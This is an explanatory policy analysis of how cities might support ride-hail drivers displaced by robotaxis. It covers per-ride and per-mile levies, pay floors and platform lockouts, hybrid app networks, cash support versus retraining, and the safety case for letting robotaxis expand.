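A levy on robotaxi companies for each ride or mile can fund help for drivers. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union wants a levy of 50 cents to $1 per robotaxi ride for a "driver transition fund", which would pay for job training, grants and other programmes, according to Axios. The levy was still a proposal in late 2026, and some of the union's demands would need state legislation.

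Axios reports that Waymo had driven more than 5.4 million autonomous miles in Atlanta by the end of March 2026. In California, Waymo drives about 8.2 miles for each completed ride, counting miles driven without a passenger. At that ratio, its Atlanta cars would have given about 660,000 rides in roughly nine months, and the levy would have raised $330,000 to $660,000.

The amount per displaced driver does not depend on fleet size, because the money brought in and the number of displaced drivers both rise in proportion to the number of robotaxis. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 robotaxis that each complete 170 rides a week, and assumes that each displaced driver worked 20 hours a week.

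| Levy per ride | Raised per year | Per displaced driver per year, if every ride replaced a driver's trip | If half of the rides did |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $4.4 million | $1,040 | $2,080 |
| $1.00 | $8.8 million | $2,080 | $4,160 |

A driver who earns $16.50 an hour after car costs and loses 20 hours of work a week loses about $17,200 a year. The levy would replace between 6% and 24% of that. Replacing all of it would require a levy of $8.25 per ride if every ride displaced a driver's trip. That is most of the $9.36 that the robotaxi's owner keeps from a $17 fare, according to the earlier estimate.

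The fund looks more useful as one-off help, because a driver is displaced only once but the levy is collected every year. A levy of $1 a ride on a fleet of constant size would raise about $10,400 per displaced driver over five years. Drivers need the money in the first year, though, and most of it would arrive later. A city could borrow against future revenue or ask companies to pay in advance. Waymo has offered a $20 million support fund, which is more than a 50-cent levy on all its estimated US rides would raise in a year. Divided among the 17,000 people working 20 hours a week whom its current fleet could replace, that comes to about $1,200 each.

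A $1 levy per trip would barely slow the spread of robotaxis. They cost about $5.50 less to run than human-driven cars on an average 4.25-mile trip, so the levy would remove less than a fifth of that advantage.

Washington's bill would have charged by the mile instead, partly to discourage companies from sending empty cars around the city, according to Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026). The first version set the rate at 15 cents a mile and the revised one at 7.5 cents, or about 60 cents per ride at Waymo's California ratio of miles to rides. A company that cut its empty driving would pay less, which would not happen under a charge per ride. After administrative costs, half the money would have gone to public transport and a quarter to transport for disabled people. Only a quarter would have gone to retraining displaced drivers, and that share would have ended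 after three years.

Business groups at the DC hearing preferred a charge per trip. The Institute for Progress objected to taxing only robotaxis, since human-driven cars also cause congestion and, by its account, more crashes. It cited an estimate that the District's petrol tax costs drivers about 1.4 cents a mile, less than a tenth of the original charge on robotaxis. This is a strong argument for charging every car for road use, but it leaves out drivers' lost income, which human-driven rides don't cause.

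### Pay floors with and without lockouts

A pay floor is a legal minimum for driver pay per trip, per mile or per hour. Places with floors include New York City, California and Massachusetts. New York City's took effect in 2019 at $17.22 an hour after expenses. It raised drivers' incomes but attracted more drivers, so each completed fewer trips. Uber and Lyft raised fares and began locking some drivers out of their apps at certain times, according to *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues, 2025).

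Ghasemi and colleagues simulated this sequence in Amsterdam, with 200 potential drivers, 2,000 travellers and two competing platforms. The simulation runs for 2,000 days, each covering four hours of the morning. Drivers choose each day between working for a platform and another job that pays €12 an hour, while travellers choose between the platforms and public transport. If a driver earns less than the floor, the platform pays the difference. The table shows the results once the market settled.

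| Pay floor | Drivers' income per hour, no lockouts | Rider's wait, no lockouts | Fare per km, no lockouts | Fare per km, with lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €12.50 | 3.5 minutes | €1.40 | not applicable |
| €9.60 | about the same | 4.4 minutes | €1.20 | €1.20 |
| €12.00 | about the same | 2.4 minutes | €1.20 | €1.60 |
| €14.40 | €14.20 | 2.0 minutes | €1.60 | €1.60 |

When platforms could not lock drivers out, the €12 floor left income unchanged but increased the number of drivers, because it removed the risk of a low-earning day. Only the highest floor raised income, and it severely reduced the platforms' profits. When platforms could lock drivers out, the two higher floors raised income for drivers who still had access, but the number of drivers fell and service for riders got worse. Lockouts also restored much of the platforms' profit.

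The simulation doesn't include robotaxis, which would probably make lockouts more attractive to platforms. A platform that locks out drivers risks losing riders who can't get a car, and robotaxis can serve some of them. The model is also small and covers only mornings in a city with good public transport.

Lyft's voluntary earnings guarantee has had more encouraging results. From February 2024, Lyft promised drivers in its major markets at least 70% of what riders paid each week, after external fees, and showed them how each fare was divided. Besides the rise in hourly earnings described earlier, *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* estimates that the change raised Los Angeles drivers' weekly hours on Lyft by 8.6% to 33.3%, with larger increases among full-time drivers than part-time ones. Riders and the platform also benefited.

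Drivers may have shifted some of the extra hours from Uber, since the researchers' early results show a stronger response among drivers who used several apps. If so, a law that covered every platform would lead to fewer extra hours. Lyft supplied the data but did not pay for the study.

A guaranteed share of each fare also doesn't make up for lost trips. A driver who completes two $15 trips an hour gets at least $21 under a 70% guarantee. If robotaxis cut that to 1.6 trips, the minimum falls to $16.80. An hourly floor that counts waiting time would make the platform cover the shortfall, but this would also give it a reason to lock drivers out of the app.

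### Whether floors attract robotaxis

Uber argues that protections for human drivers could bring robotaxis to a city sooner. Suppose a pay floor raises drivers' earnings after car costs from $16.50 to $20 an hour. At two trips an hour, each human-driven trip costs $1.75 more, while a robotaxi trip costs the same as before. If fares rise to cover the difference, a robotaxi completing 170 rides a week earns about $15,000 a year more in that city than in one without a floor. A company with a limited number of cars would send them there first, which Uber calls "regulatory arbitrage".

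The reasoning that pay floors encourage robotaxis is sound, but the locations of robotaxi services offer little support for it so far. Waymo began in Phoenix and has since moved into Texas, Georgia, Tennessee and Florida, none of which has a pay floor for app drivers. California has a pay floor and more than half of Waymo's cars, but it also has dense cities and the company's headquarters. New York City has one of the best-known floors but no robotaxi service, because the state doesn't allow it. Legal permission and population density seem to have mattered more than drivers' pay.

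A city could keep its pay floor and remove the incentive to replace drivers by taxing robotaxi rides. In the example, a levy of $1.75 a ride would cancel the advantage that the floor gives robotaxis, and the $1 levy that Atlanta's drivers want would cancel more than half of it.

Ao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating Transportation Network Companies*, model a pay floor for human drivers on a single platform that also owns robotaxis. The platform sets fares, pay, fleet size and where the robotaxis go, while drivers decide whether to work and in which zone of the city. Riders don't care which kind of car they get, and the nearest free car in their zone takes the trip. The researchers tested the results with a case study of San Francisco.

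Without regulation, the platform sends its robotaxis to the busiest areas, where they earn most. Human drivers there lose trips and move towards the suburbs, and their earnings fall. A carefully chosen pay floor raises their pay and creates more driving jobs, at almost no cost to riders. The standard economic explanation for how a minimum wage can do both is that a dominant employer normally hires fewer people than it could use, because attracting one more means raising pay for everyone. Under a floor it has to pay everyone that rate anyway, so an extra driver costs it less.

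Above a certain level, the pay floor has the opposite effect and the platform replaces most of its drivers with robotaxis. In the earlier example, another robotaxi is worth buying if riders need it in at least 57% of hours, but raising the cost of a driver from $20 to $26 an hour lowers that share to 40%. The safe level for a floor therefore falls as robotaxis get cheaper, and a floor that a city set correctly in 2026 could be too high a few years later.

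Ao and colleagues also test a rule that lets robotaxis drop passengers off in the busiest areas but not pick them up there. New York and Hong Kong already restrict some taxis in this way. In the model, the rule substantially increases drivers' surplus, improves service in the suburbs and limits growth in the total number of cars, but riders in the centre get worse service. Many of them live in places with other ways to travel, so a city might accept this tradeoff, although most trips begin in the centre.

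The Atlanta drivers' demand for a ban on robotaxi pickups at the airport is a small version of this rule. Hochul's withdrawn plan was similar and would have kept commercial robotaxis out of New York City. Neither is in force. The model also has only one platform, so it is a poor guide to a city where Waymo competes through its own app. A pickup ban there would return central trips to Uber's and Lyft's drivers, but Waymo might leave the city instead of moving its cars to the suburbs.

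### Rules that favour hybrid networks

Governments could require or reward hybrid networks, in which robotaxis and human drivers work on the same app. Truslow and Higgins make the fullest case for this in their Lyft-funded paper for the Eno Center for Transportation, which says it kept control of the findings. They found that state rules had not yet addressed the choice between hybrid and robotaxi-only networks. They wanted Washington's bill to add incentives for hybrid networks and support for people who keep driving.

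Uber expects robotaxis to serve steady demand while human drivers cover peaks, storms and places without robotaxi service. Others who expect the same compare this with cash machines and self-service checkouts, which took over some transactions but left tellers and clerks to handle the rest. An app that offers both robotaxis and human drivers also lets riders compare prices and waiting times, and drivers keep access to everyone who opens it.

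The evidence Truslow and Higgins cite does not fully support their conclusion. Gridwise data for the year to July 2025 show that trips per hour rose in the hybrid cities, Austin and Phoenix, and fell in Los Angeles and San Francisco. But pay per trip fell in both hybrid cities. Truslow and Higgins acknowledge that Austin's service was newer and that robotaxis had a smaller share of the market in the hybrid cities than in San Francisco, either of which could explain the difference.

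Their other main support is Lian and van Ryzin's model, which their conclusion describes as empirical research, although it is a theoretical model with simulations. They correctly report that a shared app with competing robotaxi suppliers is the best case for fares, but they leave out the large fall in driver numbers in the model's New York simulation, which happens even on a shared app.

Uber would gain directly from such rules. It partners with more than 25 developers of self-driving technology but earns nothing when a rider books through Waymo's app. At Uber's average US fee of $5.30 a trip, Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in California would bring the platforms almost $100 million a year, though Waymo would probably negotiate a lower fee. Some neutral-sounding rules would also favour hybrid networks. Uber suggests that cities consider standards for how busy fleets must be, which it expects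 hybrid fleets to meet more easily.

If competition from Waymo caused the fall in San Francisco's fee rates, forcing robotaxis onto the platforms' apps could hurt drivers by making Waymo a supplier to Uber and removing that pressure on fees. To protect them, a hybrid rule would also need to cover dispatch, since sending robotaxis first halved drivers' hourly earnings in the earlier example.

### Income support and retraining for contractors

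Gig drivers generally fall outside unemployment insurance, so any help for them needs its own funding and eligibility rules. In the United States, the federal Pandemic Unemployment Assistance programme paid benefits to self-employed people, including app drivers, from 2020 to 2021. It reached millions quickly but also attracted widespread fraud, partly because states had no employer to confirm claimants' earnings. Platforms hold exact records of each driver's trips and pay, so a programme for displaced drivers could avoid much of that problem if the law required platforms to share the data.

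Washington's revised bill would have retrained displaced drivers for jobs in the robotaxi industry, but the industry has few of them. At the staffing ratios given earlier, 800 robotaxis would support 150 to 340 full-time jobs, some of them remote, while displacing about 3,400 part-time drivers. Rogers reports that the bill would also have let the city set a minimum number of remote operators per robotaxi. Requiring one operator on duty for every 20 cars would create about 170 full-time jobs in an 800-car fleet, compared with 34 at one per 100. Many of these operators could be abroad unless the rule required them to work locally.

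A charge of 7.5 cents a mile on an 800-car fleet would have raised about $3.8 million a year. The quarter reserved for drivers would have come to less than $300 for each displaced driver, which would not pay for much training.

The Institute for Progress recommends cash instead of retraining. It notes that under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, complicated eligibility rules and waits of several months kept help from reaching people in time. It adds that most drivers are part-time and work in many other occupations, so no single course would suit them all. It would pay only people who had earned most of their income from driving, and would base eligibility on past work to avoid attracting new drivers. Among Uber's drivers and couriers, 15% work at least 40 hours a week. If the same share of the 3,400 displaced drivers qualified,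 each would get about $1,900 a year, compared with $280 if the money were split among all of them.

Targeting would exclude some people who are badly hurt by the loss of gig work. A parent who drives ten hours a week around school hours might not qualify, and someone who is laid off next year and finds no trips available would have no history of gig driving. General unemployment benefits that covered the self-employed would reach more of these people but would cost much more, and a levy on robotaxis could not cover the cost.

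### The case against protecting drivers

Safety is the strongest reason to let robotaxis spread quickly. Waymo reports that its cars drove 270 million autonomous miles through June 2026 and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which the Institute for Progress cites, covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

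These figures imply that robotaxis have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, or one fewer a year for every five cars that drive as much as Waymo's do in California. By this rough estimate, limiting Washington to 800 robotaxis instead of 2,400 (four companies with 600 each) would mean about 300 more injury crashes a year. Without the cap, the city would avoid one such crash a year for roughly every 11 full-time driving jobs it lost. Both estimates of avoided crashes are upper limits, because they assume that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile by an average driver. Gig drivers have fewer fatal crashes than average, and some robotaxi rides are entirely new trips.

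The safety record also varies by type of road, as the November order reported in KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) showed. A regulator that can act this quickly on a specific danger has less need for a general cap on safety grounds. If a cap is really meant to protect jobs, it is easier to judge when its supporters state that purpose.

Cheaper travel is currently a weaker argument against caps and levies, because most robotaxi rides cost more than human-driven ones. That argument could become strong if fares fell by half, since riders, including many on low incomes, vastly outnumber drivers. Caps would do the most to prevent that fall, because they limit competition between robotaxi companies. A modest levy would add at most $1 to a fare.

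The last argument is about consistency. According to China Policy, He Bin, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, points out that app drivers themselves hurt taxi drivers, and argues that app drivers can find other jobs. Governments mostly allowed that earlier disruption, and any compensation they paid was small or went largely to owners of taxi licences. In 2016, Massachusetts set aside five cents of a 20-cent charge on each app ride for the taxi industry. In 2018, New South Wales, in Australia, introduced an A$1 levy on taxi and app rides to fund an A$250 million package that paid mainly licence holders.

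The precedent could equally support treating displaced drivers better this time, since they have fewer openings than taxi drivers had when Uber arrived. The Australian levy also shows that a government can collect $1 a ride for years without stopping a new service from growing, and Atlanta could pay the money from a similar levy to drivers instead of owners.
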